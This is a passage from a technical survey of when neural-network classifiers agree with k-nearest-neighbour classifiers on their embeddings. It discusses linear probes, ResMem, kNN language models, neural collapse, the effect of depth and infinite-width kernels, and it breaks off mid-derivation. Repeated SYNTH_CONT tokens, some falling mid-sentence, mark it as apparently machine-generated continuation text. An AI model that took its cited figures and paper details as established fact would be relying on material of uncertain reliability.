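| ViT-B/16 | Self-supervised (MoCo v3) | 72.24 | 76.35 | −4.11 | 77.38 |
| Swin-T | Self-supervised (MoBY) | 68.87 | 74.68 | −5.81 | 75.52 |

With supervised training, k-NN is sometimes ahead of the linear classifier and sometimes behind it. With self-supervised training, it is behind in all seven cases, by 4.1 to 6.1 points. This makes sense if the match depends on how tightly each class clusters in the embedding space. Self-supervised training doesn't use class labels, so the network isn't taught to group images of two different frogs together. A linear probe can learn to ignore the directions in which the frogs differ, but k-NN includes every direction when it measures distance.

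For the supervised ResNet-50, k-NN trails the linear classifier by 3.36 points here but by 1.36 in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues. The linear scores are almost the same in both studies, so most of the difference comes from k-NN. Jia and colleagues subtracted the mean embedding before applying k-NN and gave closer neighbours more weight. The k-NN settings hardly mattered on CIFAR-10 but may change accuracy by as much as two points on ImageNet.

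The gap between k-NN and a linear probe can be much larger. In *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning*, Beitollahi, Setayesh and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with eleven self-supervised methods, using the same data augmentation and a modest batch size of 256. k-NN accuracy was 16 to 23 points below the linear probe's for every method. With SimCLR, for example, k-NN reached 44.8% and the probe 63.2%. Their own combined method raised these scores to 50.7% and 67.2%, which still left a gap of 16.5 points.

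k-NN can, however, beat a linear probe on embeddings learned without labels. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (Kabra, Ovsjanikov and colleagues, 2026) tested DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, and reports 81.94% for k-NN on its ImageNet embeddings and 80.1% for a linear probe on its class token. Retraining the last few layers to give similar vectors to a photograph, a depth map and a segmentation map of the same scene raised the linear probe to 83.5% but left k-NN almost unchanged at 81.97%. The retraining made the classes easier to separate with flat boundaries without giving test images better neighbours, so k-NN and linear scores evidently measure different properties of an embedding.

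Comparisons of k-NN with a linear probe often give the two classifiers different inputs. In *Growing to See* (2026), k-NN uses only the class token, while the linear probe also gets the average of the patch vectors. In *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026), the linear probe for the smaller vision transformer uses class tokens from the last four layers. A gap between the scores may therefore be due as much to the extra information as to the choice of classifier.

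None of these ImageNet comparisons reports an agreement rate. Repeating the 2018 measurement with a current model would take little compute, but CIFAR-10 would no longer be a good test set. *DINOv3* (2025) reports linear-probe accuracies of 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on CIFAR-100 for a 7-billion-parameter model. At 99.6% accuracy, two classifiers with independent mistakes would already agree on 99.2% of images, and ME could be measured on only about 40 of the 10,000 test images.

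### When neighbours improve the prediction

The averages in the last column of Jia and colleagues' results tell us more about agreement between k-NN and the linear classifier. If both choose the same class for an image, that class has the highest probability in both lists, and therefore in any weighted average of them. So averaging can change an answer only where the two classifiers disagree.

For the supervised ResNet-50, the linear classifier is 3.36 points more accurate than k-NN, so it is right and k-NN is wrong on at least 3.36% of images. Averaging the two is 0.38 points more accurate than using the linear classifier alone, so on at least another 0.38% of images the linear classifier is wrong and k-NN predicts a different class. If both measurements used the same k-NN settings, the two classifiers disagree on at least 3.74% of images, and their agreement rate is at most 0.963.

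Correcting this for chance gives a score of at most 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100. The same calculation for the self-supervised DINO ResNet-50 gives an agreement rate of at most 0.924 and a corrected score of at most 0.85. The true figures could be well below these limits.

Neighbours can also correct a network more directly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ResMem*, trained a network in the usual way and then recorded its residual on each training image, which is the correct answer minus the network's probabilities. For a new image x, their method finds the nearest training embeddings and adds a weighted average of those residuals to the network's output. This can be written as

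ResMem(x) = q(x) + v(x) − q̄(x)

where q(x) holds the network's probabilities for x, v(x) the neighbours' weighted vote, and q̄(x) the average of the network's probabilities for those same neighbours.

For example, a network might score a photograph of a rose 0.5 for "poppy" and 0.4 for "rose". If its neighbours' vote is 0.7 for rose and 0.2 for poppy, but the network had scored those neighbours 0.45 for each, the corrected score is 0.4 + 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.65 for rose and 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.45 = 0.25 for poppy. The answer changes to rose because the network underrated similar roses in its training set.

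If a network has fitted its training labels with full confidence, q̄(x) equals v(x), so the correction is zero and the network's answer doesn't change. Yang and colleagues therefore worked mainly with networks too small to fit their training data. On CIFAR-100, ResMem raised the test accuracy of an eight-layer residual network from 56.46% to 59.66%. It corrected the network's answer on 5.89% of test images and made a correct answer wrong on 2.70%. At least 8.59% of the answers therefore changed, although accuracy rose by only about 3 points.

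ResMem added less to networks that had learned more. After 128 passes through the data, it raised the same small network's accuracy from 34.0% to 49.3%, but after the full 256 passes it added only about 3 points. On ImageNet, with networks from the MobileNet-V2 family, it added 1.0 point to the smallest (60.2% to 61.2%) and 0.4 to the largest (74.7% to 75.1%). This fits the 2018 results, in which k-NN had hardly any errors to correct in a large network that had fitted CIFAR-10 almost perfectly.

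A theorem by Yang and colleagues describes the same effect in a simplified setting. The true function is linear with a weight vector of length one, but the model's weight vector is capped at a fixed length below one, so its error stays above zero however much training data there is. Adding the residual of the single nearest training point to the model's prediction brings the error down to zero as the training set grows, because that point gets closer to the query. The improvement is slow in high dimensions. The relevant part of their bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) for n training points in d dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as much data.

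Language models benefit from neighbours in a similar way. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and perplexity measures how well it does so. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, stored the embedding of each passage in a model's training text, along with the word that followed it. To predict a word, they looked up the nearest stored passages and averaged the neighbours' vote with the model's own probabilities. This lowered perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, by 2.9 points to 15.79, without further training or new text.

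Perplexity falls when a model assigns better probabilities, even if its most likely word stays the same. Yang and colleagues measured next-word accuracy, which rose from 38.01% to 40.87% when a small T5 language model used ResMem, so the neighbours changed some of its predictions.

Larger language models gain less from adding nearest neighbours, as the results for small image classifiers would suggest. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports results for several versions of GPT-2 with neighbours from WikiText-103. Perplexity fell from 18.25 to 14.84 (19%) for the smallest model and from 10.56 to 9.76 (8%) for the largest. Part of this gain may come from new information in WikiText-103, since the models were trained mainly on other text.

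## Why would a linear softmax layer agree with k-NN?

A softmax layer stores no training images, but it can give the same answers as k-NN over 50,000 of them if training has gathered each class's embeddings into a tight cluster, far from the others. Almost any sensible classification rule will then assign a test image in or near a cluster that cluster's label.

### The separation condition

Suppose that every training embedding lies within a distance r of its class mean, that any two class means are at least D apart, and that a test embedding lies within s of the mean of class A. The test embedding is then at most s + r from any training point of class A, because a path through the mean is no longer than that. It is at least D − s − r from any training point of another class. Every A point is therefore nearer than every other point if

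2(s + r) < D

Suppose, for example, that embeddings have length one and the class means are at right angles to each other. D is then about 1.41, so s + r must be below 0.71. If r is 0.1, a test embedding can be 0.6 away from its class mean, an angle of about 35 degrees, and all its nearest neighbours will still have the same label.

This explains why k hardly matters. If class A has n training images, the vote is unanimous for every k up to n. Above that, other classes start to get votes, but A still wins until k reaches 2n, when one other class could also have n votes. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, so a tie first becomes possible at k = 1,000, the only value tested in 2018 at which accuracy fell. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, so the vote would still be unanimous at that k.

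This argument holds whatever the test image's true label is. If a photograph of a cat lands in the dog cluster, k-NN labels it a dog, and so does a head that assigns that region to dogs. This is how the two can share nearly all their mistakes, as they do on CIFAR-10 (ME of 0.965).

For two classes, the same condition also guarantees that a linear SVM agrees with k-NN. The training points of the two classes are at least D − 2r apart, and the SVM puts its boundary in the middle of the widest gap. Every training point, and so every class mean, is therefore at least D/2 − r from the boundary. A test embedding within s of the mean of class A stays on A's side if s is less than D/2 − r, which is the k-NN condition rearranged.

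The condition is stricter than it needs to be in practice. It covers the worst case, in which the test embedding deviates from its class mean straight towards the other class, and a training point of that class deviates straight towards the test embedding. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated deviations are usually close to perpendicular, so the squared distance is about s² + r² to a point of the same class and about D² + s² + r² to a point of another class. With D = 1 and s = r = 0.8, the condition is far from met, yet the distances are about 1.13 and 1.51, so the same-class point is still clearly nearer. A few stray training points also have little effect when 30 neighbours vote.

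### How a linear head can compare distances

The nearest-class-centre rule gives an embedding z the class whose mean training embedding is closest. It looks quite unlike a softmax head, which multiplies and adds but never computes a distance. Expanding the squared distance to the mean μ_c of class c shows the connection:

‖z − μ_c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 μ_c · z + ‖μ_c‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class mean is closest. If all the class means have the same length, the last term is also the same for every class. Only the middle term then differs between classes, so the closest mean is the one with the largest dot product μ_c · z. A head with equal offsets and weights proportional to the class means ranks the classes by these dot products, so it always picks the class with the closest mean.

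For example, let the means be (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B, and let z be (0.7, 0.4). The dot products are 0.7 and 0.4, so the head predicts A. The squared distances are 0.25 and 0.85, so the nearest-class-centre rule also predicts A. The squared distances differ by 0.60, which is twice the difference between the dot products.

*Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* (Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu, 2020) proves that a softmax head without offsets picks the class whose centre is nearest to the embedding, for some set of centres equally far from the origin. The proof adds one fixed vector v to every class's weights. For an embedding z, this changes all the logits by the same amount, v · z, so the prediction stays the same. If the embedding has enough dimensions, v can be chosen to give all the weight vectors the same length, barring special cases such as three weight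 vectors on one line. The class with the largest logit is then the one whose shifted weight vector is nearest to z, so the shifted weights are the centres. They can be far from any training data. Calling a softmax head a nearest-centre rule is therefore almost uninformative unless the centres are specified, and the claim worth testing is that they are the means of the training embeddings.

### Neural collapse

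Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) tested it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. The terminal phase starts when a network makes no more mistakes on its training set. The loss is still above zero at that point, because the network can always become more confident, so training can go on. They found that four things happen during this phase, and named the pattern neural collapse:

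- **NC1, variability collapse.** The embeddings of each class gather at their class mean.
- **NC2, symmetry of the means.** Measured from the average of all the class means, the class means become equally long and equally far apart, at the largest angle that allows this. Three means form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), which for ten classes gives about 96 degrees.
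- **NC3, alignment of the head.** Each class's weights point in the same direction as its mean, again measured from the average of the means.
- **NC4, nearest class centre.** The network's prediction becomes the class with the closest mean.

In the separation condition, NC1 makes r small and NC2 makes D large. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) similarly describes collapse as within-class variance shrinking relative to the distance between class means.

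Papyan and colleagues ran experiments on seven datasets, from MNIST to a subset of ImageNet, with three families of networks (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). They trained 480 networks, varying the learning rate, and kept the one with the lowest final test error for each pairing of dataset and network family. They trained for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets, without data augmentation.

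They measured NC4 on test images, so it is directly relevant to agreement. At intervals during training, they computed the share of test images that the network and the nearest-class-centre rule classified differently, and this share fell towards zero as training went on. Test accuracy also rose in 18 of the 21 pairings between the first pass with no training errors and the last pass, though the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points.

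Papyan and colleagues also proved that NC1 and NC2 lead to NC3 and NC4 if the head is the best one for the given embeddings. For cross-entropy, they rely on an earlier theorem by Soudry and colleagues, which shows that for almost any fixed embeddings that flat boundaries can separate, gradient descent turns the head towards the widest-margin linear classifier, like an SVM. Once each class has collapsed to a single point, the widest-margin boundary between two classes is halfway between their means and perpendicular to the line joining them. Every point on that boundary is equally far from the two means, so the SVM and the nearest-class-centre rule are the same. With more than two classes, the symmetry in NC2 makes this true for all of them at once.

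k-NN joins them too. If all n training points of a class sit exactly at its mean, the nearest training points are simply the points at the nearest mean, for any k up to n. Under complete collapse, the head, the SVM, the nearest-class-centre rule and k-NN are four procedures with one set of answers.

Collapse may also explain why PCA mattered so little in the 2018 experiments. The means of n collapsed classes differ along only n − 1 directions. Sixty-four dimensions are therefore more than enough for the nine directions in CIFAR-10 but too few for the 99 in CIFAR-100, so PCA must move some CIFAR-100 clusters closer together. CIFAR-100 accuracy fell only at k = 1,000, where the vote is easiest to change. Cohen and colleagues did not measure collapse, so this evidence is indirect.

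### Collapse is incomplete, especially on test images

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured the spread of training and test embeddings separately. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the training embeddings' spread shrank towards zero, but the test embeddings' spread did not. They found no collapse on test images for any of their five datasets. Even the training embeddings kept some spread in several cases, such as VGG networks on CIFAR-10.

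We can't expect every test image to collapse fully onto its correct class mean. If this held for every trained network, even one trained on ten images would classify new images as well as any method could.

So s does not go to zero, but agreement doesn't need it to. Let d₁ be the distance from a test embedding to the nearest class mean and d₂ the distance to the second nearest. All the training points of the nearest class are within d₁ + r, and all the others are at least d₂ − r away. k-NN and the nearest-class-centre rule therefore give the same answer whenever

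d₂ − d₁ > 2r

Only the training spread r appears here. As r shrinks, the strip around the class boundaries where the two rules can disagree gets thinner, however scattered the test embeddings are. Test spread does affect accuracy, since widely scattered test embeddings are more likely to be nearest to the wrong mean.

Hui and colleagues also varied the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, always stopping training at the same very low loss. With more data, the test embeddings became less spread out, while the training embeddings became more spread out. More data should therefore improve accuracy, but it need not make k-NN agree more closely with the softmax layer.

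Collapse is also much weaker on hard datasets. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that, in the results of Papyan and colleagues, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST but above 1 on the ImageNet subset. This fits the larger differences between k-NN and the head on ImageNet. k-NN still comes within about one to three points of a supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which is less surprising given that high-dimensional distances can still separate classes when within-class variance is large.

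### Why training would produce clusters

Cross-entropy favours uniform outputs within a class, even though it has no term for the distance between embeddings. Kothapalli (2022) explains why in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the theory. If a network gives different logits to different frog photographs, replacing them all with their average never increases the total loss on those photographs, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits. If the length of the logit vectors is also limited, the loss is lowest when the class averages form the symmetric pattern of NC2.

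To extend this from the network's outputs to its embeddings, most theoretical work uses an unconstrained features model, which treats each training image's embedding as numbers that training can set to any values. This simplification is reasonable for a network large enough to fit anything, but it leaves out the images themselves, so the model can't be used to predict where a new image's embedding would be.

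Recent work has included the network itself in the analysis, with mixed results. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved that, for ResNets and transformers with a penalty on large weights, the parameters with the lowest possible loss produce an approximately collapsed embedding, and that the approximation improves with depth.

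*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a different model, a stack of linear layers on top of free embeddings, with no penalty. With one layer, neural collapse is the best solution. With three or more layers and at least four classes, it is still a stable solution, but others are better. In the limit of many layers, the best solution of the kind the paper analyses spaces the class means evenly around a circle. Ten means on a circle of radius one are 0.62 from their neighbours, compared with 1.49 in the symmetric arrangement of NC2, so the room for s + r falls from 0.75 to 0.31. The paper also shows that a wide network with random starting weights moves towards collapse early in training, which may be why real networks rarely end up with their class means on a circle.

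A linear model also lets researchers calculate how fast clusters tighten. In *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026) show that each layer multiplies the ratio of within-class to between-class variance by the same factor. With a factor of 0.9, for example, ten layers would leave about 35% of the original ratio. The result assumes a symmetry among the inputs that real images do not have.

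The four properties need not appear together. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that NC4 is largely uncorrelated with the other three across optimisers and learning rates. This is compatible with the proof that NC1 and NC2 lead to NC4, because the proof concerns complete collapse. Two classification rules can already agree on almost every image while the clusters are fairly loose, and further tightening then has little effect on their agreement.

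### A network that compares images with class averages

In one unusual setting, theory can derive the whole rule that a network learns. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, by Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), studies multilayer perceptrons trained on correctly labelled images in which random values have replaced most of the pixels. A person can hardly recognise the images when 80% of the pixels are replaced, but networks trained on them still classified about 70% or more of clean test images correctly on MNIST and two similar datasets.

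For very wide networks and very heavy corruption, the main part of the score for class i is proportional to

x · (m_i − m)

where x is the clean test image, m_i is the average of the clean training images in class i, and m is the average of all the training images. By the expansion above, picking the highest score is the same as picking the nearest class average if the averages have equal length. The network never sees a clean training image. But the random pixels largely cancel out over thousands of examples, and what remains is the class average.

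With two fitted constants, the formula matched the average outputs of real networks almost exactly at 97% corruption, but the networks began to deviate from it below about 90%. The result therefore doesn't cover networks trained on clean photographs. It also uses averages of pixels, not of embeddings as in neural collapse. But it does show that a trained network can classify well without relying on any individual neighbour, since a single training image carries almost no information here.

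### When the classes are spread out

The rules can disagree when a class is not tightly clustered. Suppose embeddings are single numbers. Class A has training points at −0.1, 0 and 0.1, class B has them at 2, 6 and 10, and the query is at 1.8.

The mean of A is 0 and the mean of B is 6, so the nearest-class-centre rule picks A. The nearest neighbour is the B point at 2, so k-NN with k = 1 picks B. The next two neighbours are the A points at 0.1 and 0, so k-NN with k = 3 picks A. The maximum-margin linear rule puts its boundary midway between 0.1 and 2, at 1.05, and picks B.

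Now move the B points to 5.9, 6 and 6.1, leaving the mean of B where it was.

| Rule | Boundary with B at 2, 6, 10 | Class of the query | Boundary with B at 5.9, 6, 6.1 | Class of the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class centre | 3 | A | 3 | A |
| k-NN, k = 3 | 3 | A | 3 | A |
| k-NN, k = 1 | 1.05 | B | 3 | A |
| Maximum-margin linear | 1.05 | B | 3 | A |

In the spread-out version, any query between 1.05 and 3 splits the four rules into the same two pairs. This includes the B training point at 2, which is closer to the mean of A than to the mean of B, so the nearest-class-centre rule gets it wrong while the linear rule gets it right. In the tight version, all four boundaries are in the same place, so we can't tell which rule produced an answer from any query away from the boundary.

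The example also shows that "the network behaves like k-NN" can be ambiguous unless k is specified. A softmax head trained for long enough on the spread-out points would approach the maximum-margin boundary. The head would then agree with k-NN about the query if k were 1 but disagree if k were 3.

### Do the weights encode a neighbour search?

Tight, well-separated clusters would produce high agreement without the neighbour search that Cohen and colleagues propose.

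The size of the softmax layer favours the simpler account. On CIFAR-10 the layer has 6,410 parameters, exactly enough for one centre per class, so any information about individual neighbours would have to be in the parameters that compute the embedding. Those parameters do place a new frog photograph near the training frogs, and in that loose sense they encode its neighbours. This supports the paper's other conjecture, that the network learns a metric under which k-NN works well.

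A neighbour search would also need to distinguish one training image of a frog from another, but collapse removes those differences from the embedding. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network trained only to separate two broad groups of five classes each. If every image ended up at one of two points, no classifier using those embeddings could get more than 20% on the original ten classes. They then trained networks on two broad groups of digits or photographs and retrained them on the finer classes. Networks that had collapsed more before retraining had lower test accuracy afterwards. Collapse is only partial in practice, so some information about individual images may survive, but training tends to remove it.

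Cohen and colleagues offer two arguments for their proposal. They first cite the universal approximation theorem, under which a large enough network can approximate almost any function, including k-NN. The theorem applies equally to the nearest-class-centre rule, so it gives no reason to prefer either. They also note that networks take longer to memorise random labels than true ones, which they would expect if training time depends on how complicated the stored information is. But forming a few clean clusters should also be quicker than fitting 50,000 arbitrary labels.

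Kothapalli cites the 2018 experiments as evidence for NC4, the nearest-class-centre rule. The agreement figures fit that reading as well as they fit a neighbour search. Cohen and colleagues did not test the nearest-class-centre rule, which would have been the most useful control. The informative images are those on which that rule and k-NN predict different classes, as they do for the query at 1.8. If the network usually agreed with k-NN on these images, a single centre per class could not explain its predictions, though an SVM-like boundary still might.

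## Does agreement grow as networks get deeper?

Cohen and colleagues report that agreement with k-NN approaches 100% as a network deepens. Their evidence comes from three networks: a perceptron with two layers of weights, LeNet with a few, and a Wide-ResNet with 28. Agreement increases in roughly that order. But the networks also differ in design, training and accuracy, so the comparison alone can't show that depth is the cause.

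### The 2018 comparison

The contrast is clearest in ME. On CIFAR-10, k-NN repeats 96.5% of the Wide-ResNet's mistakes but only about 80% of LeNet's. The perceptron scores lower on both MC and ME, except for an MC of about 0.997 on MNIST. That exception is weak evidence that the perceptron classifies like k-NN, because any two accurate classifiers have a high MC, and high accuracy is easy to reach on MNIST.

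The difference between LeNet and the Wide-ResNet remains after correcting for chance agreement. LeNet's accuracies appear only in plots, but ME is enough to estimate roughly how often it disagrees with k-NN. Let e be LeNet's error rate, and suppose k-NN is about equally accurate. With an ME of 0.8, k-NN gives a different answer on a fifth of the images LeNet gets wrong, or 0.2e of all images. At most, k-NN gets all of these right, and since the two are about equally accurate, it can then get only about as many wrong among the images LeNet gets right. The two therefore disagree on between 0.2e and 0.4e of all images. If their mistakes were independent, with K classes, they would disagree on 2e − e²K/(K − 1) of all images.

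| Dataset | Illustrative LeNet error | LeNet's corrected score | Wide-ResNet's corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.80–0.90 | about 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 0.77–0.88 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 0.71–0.86 | 0.95 |

The error rates are guesses, but other plausible values would change the ranges only slightly. If ME is near 0.8 on all three datasets, LeNet matches k-NN less closely than the Wide-ResNet does on each.

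The perceptron's results on MNIST are harder to interpret. The paper gives a gap of 4.44% between the perceptron's accuracy and k-NN's, but with an MC of 0.997, k-NN can trail the perceptron by at most 0.3 points. Both figures can be right only if k-NN is ahead, which would require the perceptron to misclassify more than 4% of the digits and k-NN to correct most of those mistakes. If the perceptron's error were 6%, for example, ME could be no higher than 0.21. A later version of the paper reports that k-NN had the same test accuracy as the network in every case, which is inconsistent with a gap in either direction. The perceptron's MNIST scores are therefore poor evidence about depth.

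The ranking also changes during training. On all three datasets, LeNet is ahead early and the Wide-ResNet overtakes it later. Cohen and colleagues suggest that LeNet generalises sooner because it has few parameters, and that the Wide-ResNet's greater capacity to memorise helps it at the end. Stopping the runs early would have reversed the conclusion about depth.

### Other differences between the three networks

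All three networks have 640-dimensional embeddings, a length-normalising layer and the same batch size, which rules out some explanations, but they differ in many other ways.

| | Perceptron | LeNet | Wide-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | No | Yes | Yes |
| Residual connections | No | No | Yes |
| Weight decay on MNIST | None | None | 0.0008 |
| Weight decay on CIFAR-10 | None | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
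| Weight decay on CIFAR-100 | None | 0.01 | 0.0008 |

On CIFAR-10, LeNet's penalty on large weights is ten times as strong as the Wide-ResNet's. The perceptron has no convolution, so it has to learn to recognise a frog separately at each position in the image. This alone could leave its classes poorly separated, however many layers it had.

The networks also differ in how well they fit their training images. The next table gives the generalisation gap (test error minus training error, in percentage points) for each network and for k-NN on its embeddings.

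| | MNIST: network, k-NN | CIFAR-10: network, k-NN | CIFAR-100: network, k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.8, 0.4 | 5.0, 4.9 | 2.6, 5.3 |
| LeNet | 0.3, 0.2 | 6.8, 7.9 | 39.1, 39.7 |
| Wide-ResNet | 0.6, 0.7 | 4.8, 4.8 | 21.1, 21.1 |

Cohen and colleagues conclude from these figures that a network and k-NN generalise more alike as the network deepens. This holds on CIFAR-100, where the difference between the two gaps falls from 2.7 points to 0.6 and then to zero. On CIFAR-10, however, the difference rises from 0.1 points for the perceptron to 1.1 for the deeper LeNet.

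The perceptron's small gap on CIFAR-100 is a sign of poor fit. The Wide-ResNet has a test error of about 21% there and a gap of 21.1 points, so it misclassifies almost none of its training images. The perceptron's gap is only 2.6 points, but its test error must be far higher than 2.6%, so it must also misclassify a large share of its training images. Neural collapse tightens the clusters mainly after a network has stopped making training mistakes, and the perceptron never reached that stage. The three networks may therefore match k-NN to different degrees because they fit their training data to different degrees, and depth may matter only because it helps a network fit.

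One result from Cohen and colleagues supports this reading. Their perceptron, trained on MNIST with full-batch gradient descent and a very large initial step size of 10, matched k-NN closely with only two layers.

Deeper networks tend to be more accurate, which makes comparisons across designs hard to interpret. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found a correlation of 0.64 between depth and accuracy across 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, and 0.61 after controlling for the number of parameters. The chance correction doesn't fully remove this problem, because an accurate network may also have better-separated classes.

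### Changing only the number of layers

A better test would vary the depth of one architecture and measure agreement with k-NN at each depth. None of the studies described here does this. Some vary depth but measure how tightly the classes cluster, which is related to agreement but different from it.

Súkeník and colleagues tested their theory that deeper networks come closer to collapse. They trained ResNets and transformers with 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews, giving each model 5,000 passes through the training data and using five random seeds. The measures of collapse in the last layer improved with depth across the datasets and architectures. Training was unstable in the language experiments, so they report only the runs that converged.

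Their proof also gives a reason for the trend. A penalty on squared weights is higher for one large change than for many small changes with the same combined effect. Suppose a chain of residual blocks has to multiply a number by 2.718, and each block multiplies it by 1 + x, where x is the block's weight.

| Blocks | Weight x in each block | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.718 | 2.95 |
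| 10 | 0.105 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

A deep enough network can move every training embedding to its ideal position with almost no penalty, and for cross-entropy, the ideal positions are those of complete collapse. In the best solution, the remaining distance from collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, so quadrupling the number of blocks roughly halves the distance.

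This argument doesn't carry over directly to the Wide-ResNet, whose blocks have two convolutional layers each. In the one-number example, a block with two equal weights multiplies by 1 + x², and the sum of squared weights then stays close to 2 regardless of the number of blocks. Súkeník and colleagues prove their result for two-layer blocks only if the penalty on those blocks shrinks as the network gets deeper. The Wide-ResNet was trained with a constant penalty. For that case, they show that networks never reach collapse on some datasets, but they don't establish how close the best solution comes.

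If the training clusters tighten with depth and the softmax head follows the class centres, k-NN and the head are likely to agree more closely in deeper networks.

In *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022) varied the depth of plain convolutional networks and perceptrons, keeping the layers equally wide. In convolutional networks with 400 channels per layer, trained on CIFAR-10, clustering grew stronger with depth on both training and test images, but the benefit levelled off. In networks with at least eight hidden layers, the nearest-class-centre rule already classified almost every training image correctly by the eighth layer, so further layers had few training images left to separate.

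They also report the test error of narrower networks, trained on part of the data:

| Dataset | Hidden layers | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10, 12, 15 | 0.75%, 0.74%, 0.74% |
| Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 10, 12, 15 | 9.96%, 9.96%, 9.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16, 18, 20 | 26.59%, 26.53%, 26.48% |

These networks would be well suited to the missing test of whether agreement with k-NN grows with depth, because their accuracy barely changes as they get deeper. A change in agreement could therefore not come from a change in accuracy. But their range of depths is narrow, and the test would also need much shallower networks that still fit the training data.

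Success with the nearest-class-centre rule doesn't guarantee that k-NN does well. Galanti and colleagues give the example of two classes spread around circles of radius one, centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The circles touch at the origin. Every other point is closer to its own class centre, so the nearest-class-centre rule makes no mistakes. But the two classes come arbitrarily close together near the origin, so a vote among 30 neighbours there could easily include points from both.

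The evidence from another measure, effective dimension, is less clear. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions along which a network's representations vary substantially. Yadav computed it for the final representations of eleven networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the training data. With ten classes, complete, symmetric collapse would give a value of 9.

| Network | Test accuracy | Effective dimension |
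|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.39% | 4.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 94.61% | 3.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.13% | 3.5 |
| VGG-11 | 89.50% | 2.7 |
| VGG-13 | 91.06% | 3.0 |

The deeper ResNets are further from 9, while the deeper VGG network is slightly closer. Five networks are too few to establish a trend, and ResNet-50 uses a different type of block from the other two ResNets. Still, the figures give reason to doubt that extra layers always bring a network closer to collapse after an ordinary amount of training.

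*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) reports agreement with k-NN, but measures it after the softmax, where each image's vector is its list of class probabilities. The network and k-NN agreed on every image in most of the models, and disagreed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 in the others. An image's neighbours there have nearly the same class probabilities, so they usually have the same predicted class too. With agreement this high, depth can make almost no difference, and the results don't measure how well k-NN works one step earlier, on the embeddings.

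### Infinitely wide and deep networks

Some networks become exact nearest-neighbour classifiers as they deepen, at least in theory. In *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) showed that a fully connected network can become any of three different classifiers as its width, and then its depth, grows without limit. Which one it becomes depends on its activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input.

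Their analysis relies on the neural tangent kernel. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs. For a network f with weights W, this one is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where the gradient ∇f(x) lists how quickly the output for x changes with each weight in W. If two inputs have similar gradients, a training step on one also changes the output for the other, and K is large. In the simplest case, f(x) = w · x, the gradient is x itself and the kernel is just the dot product x · x′.

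In an ordinary network, the kernel changes as the weights change. In an infinitely wide one with suitable starting weights, it stays fixed throughout training. The trained network is then equivalent to a kernel machine, which for two classes labelled −1 and +1 predicts

sign(y Kₙ⁻¹ k(x))

Here y is the row of training labels, Kₙ holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and k(x) holds the kernel values between each training input and the new input x. The architecture alone determines the kernel, so the labels don't affect which inputs count as similar.

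Radhakrishnan and colleagues assume that the inputs have length one and no negative coordinates. The dot product z of two inputs is then between 0 and 1, and a larger z means a smaller distance. Two averages determine what happens as depth grows, A = E[φ(u)] and A′ = E[φ′(u)], where φ is the activation function, φ′ is its derivative, and u is a standard normal random variable.

| A | A′ | Classifier at infinite depth |
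|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1-NN: the label of the nearest training input |
| 0 | Not 0 | Singular kernel: a vote in which closer inputs count for more |
| Not 0 | Any value | Majority vote: the commonest training label, whatever the input |

The last row has a gap. The proof covers most activations with a non-zero mean, including ReLU, but some borderline cases remain open.

#### An activation that gives 1-NN

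For φ(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, A is 0 because the mean of u² is 1. The derivative, √2 x, also has a mean of 0, so A′ is 0 and the limit is 1-NN.

The kernel shows how this happens. Each hidden layer squares the similarity, and with L hidden layers the recursion used by Radhakrishnan and colleagues gives

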